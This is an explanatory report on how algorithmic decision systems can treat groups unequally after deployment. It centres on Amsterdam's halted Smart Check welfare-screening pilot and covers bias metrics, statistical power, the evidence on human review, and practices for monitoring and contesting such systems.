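Software that applies the right rule and passes every test before launch can still treat groups unequally once it is in use. The people it scores may differ from those in the test data, and staff may respond to its output in ways that nobody tested. Amsterdam had this problem with a model for screening welfare applications and stopped using it.

### Why results change after launch

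Suppose the lender tests its model on people who apply at its branches, then starts taking applications online. If the website attracts many recent immigrants in group B with short credit histories, the model will underestimate the creditworthiness of more of group B's applicants than it did in testing. The gap in approvals will grow even though nobody has changed the model.

Records of outcomes may also be wrong or incomplete. A welfare office, for example, learns of errors only in files that someone has checked. If caseworkers have checked one group's files more often than others', the records will include a larger share of that group's errors.

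An agency's earlier decisions about whom to check can distort its later ones. Imagine two districts with equal numbers of benefit claimants, where 10% of the claimants in each have made a mistake. The agency checks 200 people in the first district and 100 in the second, and finds 20 mistakes and 10. A program that counts mistakes found per claimant will rate the first district twice as risky and send more investigators there, who will find more mistakes. Counting mistakes found per check would avoid this, since that rate is 10% in both districts.

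Disparities can also shrink over time. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment service. The gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so a single test in either year would have given a poor estimate of the gap in the other.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

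When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

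The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

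The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in this data. The city had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but its caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

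Here a false positive is someone the model flags whose application did not warrant investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, calculated several measures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
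| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so every group should carry the same burden. It rejected the last measure, on which Dutch applicants did worse, as too concerned with the model's efficiency.

The city's choice is also practical, because it needs outcome data only for the people flagged. But it can hide unequal treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. In these data, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of each whole group, the city would have met its goal, but the false positive rate would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for others.

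### Correcting the first bias

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged files, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

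The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before automating a decision. The caseworkers had a different bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data by nationality. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western nationals, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had not tried to correct other disparities. The gap between men and women remained, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city later said its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

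Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. That goes too far, because an improvement on one measure does not always make another worse.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran for three to five months between April and August 2023, depending on the account, and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these same groups more often.

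Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. It published its data and method, so its account is easier to check. But privacy law required the city to run the tests and send back totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

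The cut-off was probably part of the problem. A model trained on cases where more than half deserved investigation will flag too many people in a population where few do. Raising the cut-off could have fixed that, but a cut-off that was too low would not explain why the disparities had reversed.

The accounts also disagree about whether the model could be compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening, leaving nothing to compare it with. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, says that an enforcement employee checked the model's label, which would not be an independent comparison because the employee had already seen the label.

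In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. Council members agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### How much the pilot could show

How easily chance could have produced the gap between women and men depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose there were 800 women and 800 men. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, chance alone would do so only about one time in 30.

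A city can work out beforehand how many cases it needs. Suppose it wants to detect a difference between false positive rates of 25% and 30%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²**

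where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. This gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 1,250.

That figure includes only people who did not warrant investigation, because nobody else can be a false positive. If they make up nine in ten applicants, the city needs about 2,800 applications in total. If the group with the higher false positive rate makes up only a fifth of applicants, the city needs about 4,500. With the same one-fifth share and 1,600 applications, it would detect a real five-point gap between the groups only about four times in ten.

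The pilot could therefore reveal a large disparity but could not rule out a moderate one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. His request was statistically reasonable, since collecting 4,500 applications at the pilot's pace would have taken eight to 14 months. But the extra testing would have exposed thousands more applicants to a model that had shown little benefit. The city could have collected the same evidence more safely by running the model in the background while caseworkers made the decisions, and having experts check a sample of files, including some that neither the model nor the caseworkers had flagged.

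### Whether the city should have tried

The safeguards on Smart Check arguably worked. The city tested the model before it affected anyone, compared it with the existing process, let journalists examine it and stopped when the results were poor. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, observed that stopping meant going back to caseworkers who had biases of their own. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

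Others think the city should not have tried. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in particular postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. He also questioned whether a government may judge people's future behaviour from data about the past. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) offers scientific and legal arguments for challenging risk profiling by states in high-risk areas. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics.

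In March 2022, the council of welfare recipients and their representatives objected that using everyone's data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 1,600 applications would include 48 fraudulent ones, and even a false positive rate of 10% would put about 155 honest people under suspicion. This comparison is a little unfair because the model also looked for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt. Still, when fraud is this rare, a model must be very accurate to help more people than it burdens.

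Stopping the pilot was the right decision on the evidence, mainly because it had not shown a clear benefit to weigh against the risk. But certainty that a system does not discriminate is a poor standard, because no test can provide it and the caseworkers would not have met it either. Nor does one failed model show that every such model must fail. Still, the city had tested its model on real applicants even though their representatives advised against it, so the episode only weakly supports the view that careful procedure is enough.

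### Whether human review reduces disparity

Amsterdam had arranged for three employees to handle each flagged application before a final decision, and had trained staff not to trust the model too much. Reviewers' decisions can correct a model's bias, but they can also introduce bias when the model is fair. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups of equal size. If reviewers clear 60 from one group and 40 from the other, people in the second group are 50% more likely to face a needless investigation.

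Laboratory evidence gives some reason for concern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants judged pretrial cases with or without a risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

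Research on courts is less clear. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a survey of 21 articles that found little evidence of disparate effects by race or ethnicity. The review also reports that people often override recommendations, and that a minority of judges do better than the algorithm. However, many of the underlying studies are weak.

The best recent evidence that people and software can work well together comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children whom callers had reported to an American agency as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 predicting the child's risk of entering foster care.

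Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, but with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. Children in the group with the score also had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though that result alone falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Grimon and Mills then simulated a rule under which the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. Under this rule, more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than under the social workers' decisions, with or without the score.

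The trial included only 170 Black children, and some comparisons involve as few as 23 in a group. Gaps in children's health also appeared to narrow by 50–80%, but these estimates are too imprecise to rule out no change. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, but it came from a software error that Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

The working conditions probably mattered as well. The teams discussed each family, had information the model lacked, and could ignore the score. A clerk who has to approve hundreds of flags a day has none of these advantages, so adding a reviewer may not produce the same benefit.

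### What to record and how often to test

For each case, the organisation should record:

- the inputs, the score, the cut-off and the version of the model
- what staff did with the result, and their reason if they overrode it
- the final outcome, including any appeal, and how long the person waited
- the person's group where the law allows, in a file that caseworkers cannot see

Checking a system in use also requires records of the people it did not select. The employment service in Barcelona kept no record of the candidates the search software left out or the keywords staff had used, and it did not systematically collect data on what happened after it sent employers a shortlist. About 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. Galdón-Clavell found no candidates aged 55 or over in the process, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. A group with no candidates has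 no selection rate, so an organisation should also compare its applicants with the population it is supposed to serve.

The organisation can check a small random sample of unflagged cases to find out whom the system misses. Reviewing the files is usually enough, and spares honest people a home visit. The organisation can also look for disadvantaged groups that nobody thought to test. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examined a rule for checking student grants that had contributed to indirect discrimination, using a program that sorts people into clusters without data on their ethnicity. The cluster with the largest disparity contained more students who were in vocational education and lived close to their parents. Someone still has to find out whether such a cluster corresponds to a protected group.

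Staff can check missing data, the number of cases flagged and override rates every month. They should test for disparities once there are enough cases, and again after any change to the model, the cut-off, the application form or the law. A yearly audit, which New York requires for hiring tools, can miss a problem that starts a week later. Article 72 of the AI Act will require monitoring of high-risk systems after they go on the market, starting on 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems.

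Frequent testing produces false alarms, just as testing many groups does. The organisation can set a tolerance in advance and check whether the range of plausible values for the gap lies inside it, rather than only asking whether each gap is significant. With the 4,500 applications in the earlier example, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. Suppose the city tolerates a gap of up to five points, which is a management rule and not a legal safe harbour. A measured gap of one point is then within the tolerance, and a gap of nine points is beyond it. If the measured gap is four points, the true gap could be inside or outside the tolerance, so the city should look for a cause and collect more data while limiting what the system can do.

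### Who can stop it, and how people can object

Someone outside the project team should have the power to halt the system, because the team has usually invested years in it. In Amsterdam, the staff wanted to continue. Before launch, the organisation should write down the conditions for halting, which should include a disparity beyond the tolerance, a failure to deliver the promised benefit, and evidence that is still unclear by a set deadline. The organisation also needs a fallback that it has tested for bias.

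Switching the software off may not end its influence. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that staff can go on using a withdrawn system's categories and thresholds as informal good practice. It also describes Amazon's recruiting tool. Amazon abandoned the tool because the company could not reliably correct a gender bias, but a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. Managers should withdraw the old guidance and keep testing the decisions staff make without the software. They should also correct public claims about the system. Amsterdam's register entry marks Smart Check as out of use, but in September 2025 it still contained the claim that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process.

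Applicants need to know that software flagged them, which information it used and how to correct that information. They also need to be able to challenge an investigation while it is under way, because an applicant who is later cleared has no refusal to appeal, even if the benefit arrived weeks late. The person who hears the challenge should not have made the original decision, and should be able to pay the benefit while considering the challenge.

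Institutions often resist such challenges. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists responses such as denying responsibility, playing down the harm and restricting how people can object. In one of its cases, a US state's software had given disabled people too few hours of home care. The flaws came out only when a lawsuit forced the state to disclose how the software worked. The state replaced the software in 2019.

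The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in welfare decisions. Telling people they could appeal to a human administrator raised their trust only slightly, and benefit recipients were consistently more sceptical than others. An organisation should record appeals by group and check them for patterns, but a low number of appeals does not prove that the system is fair, because many people who are wrongly flagged will never complain.
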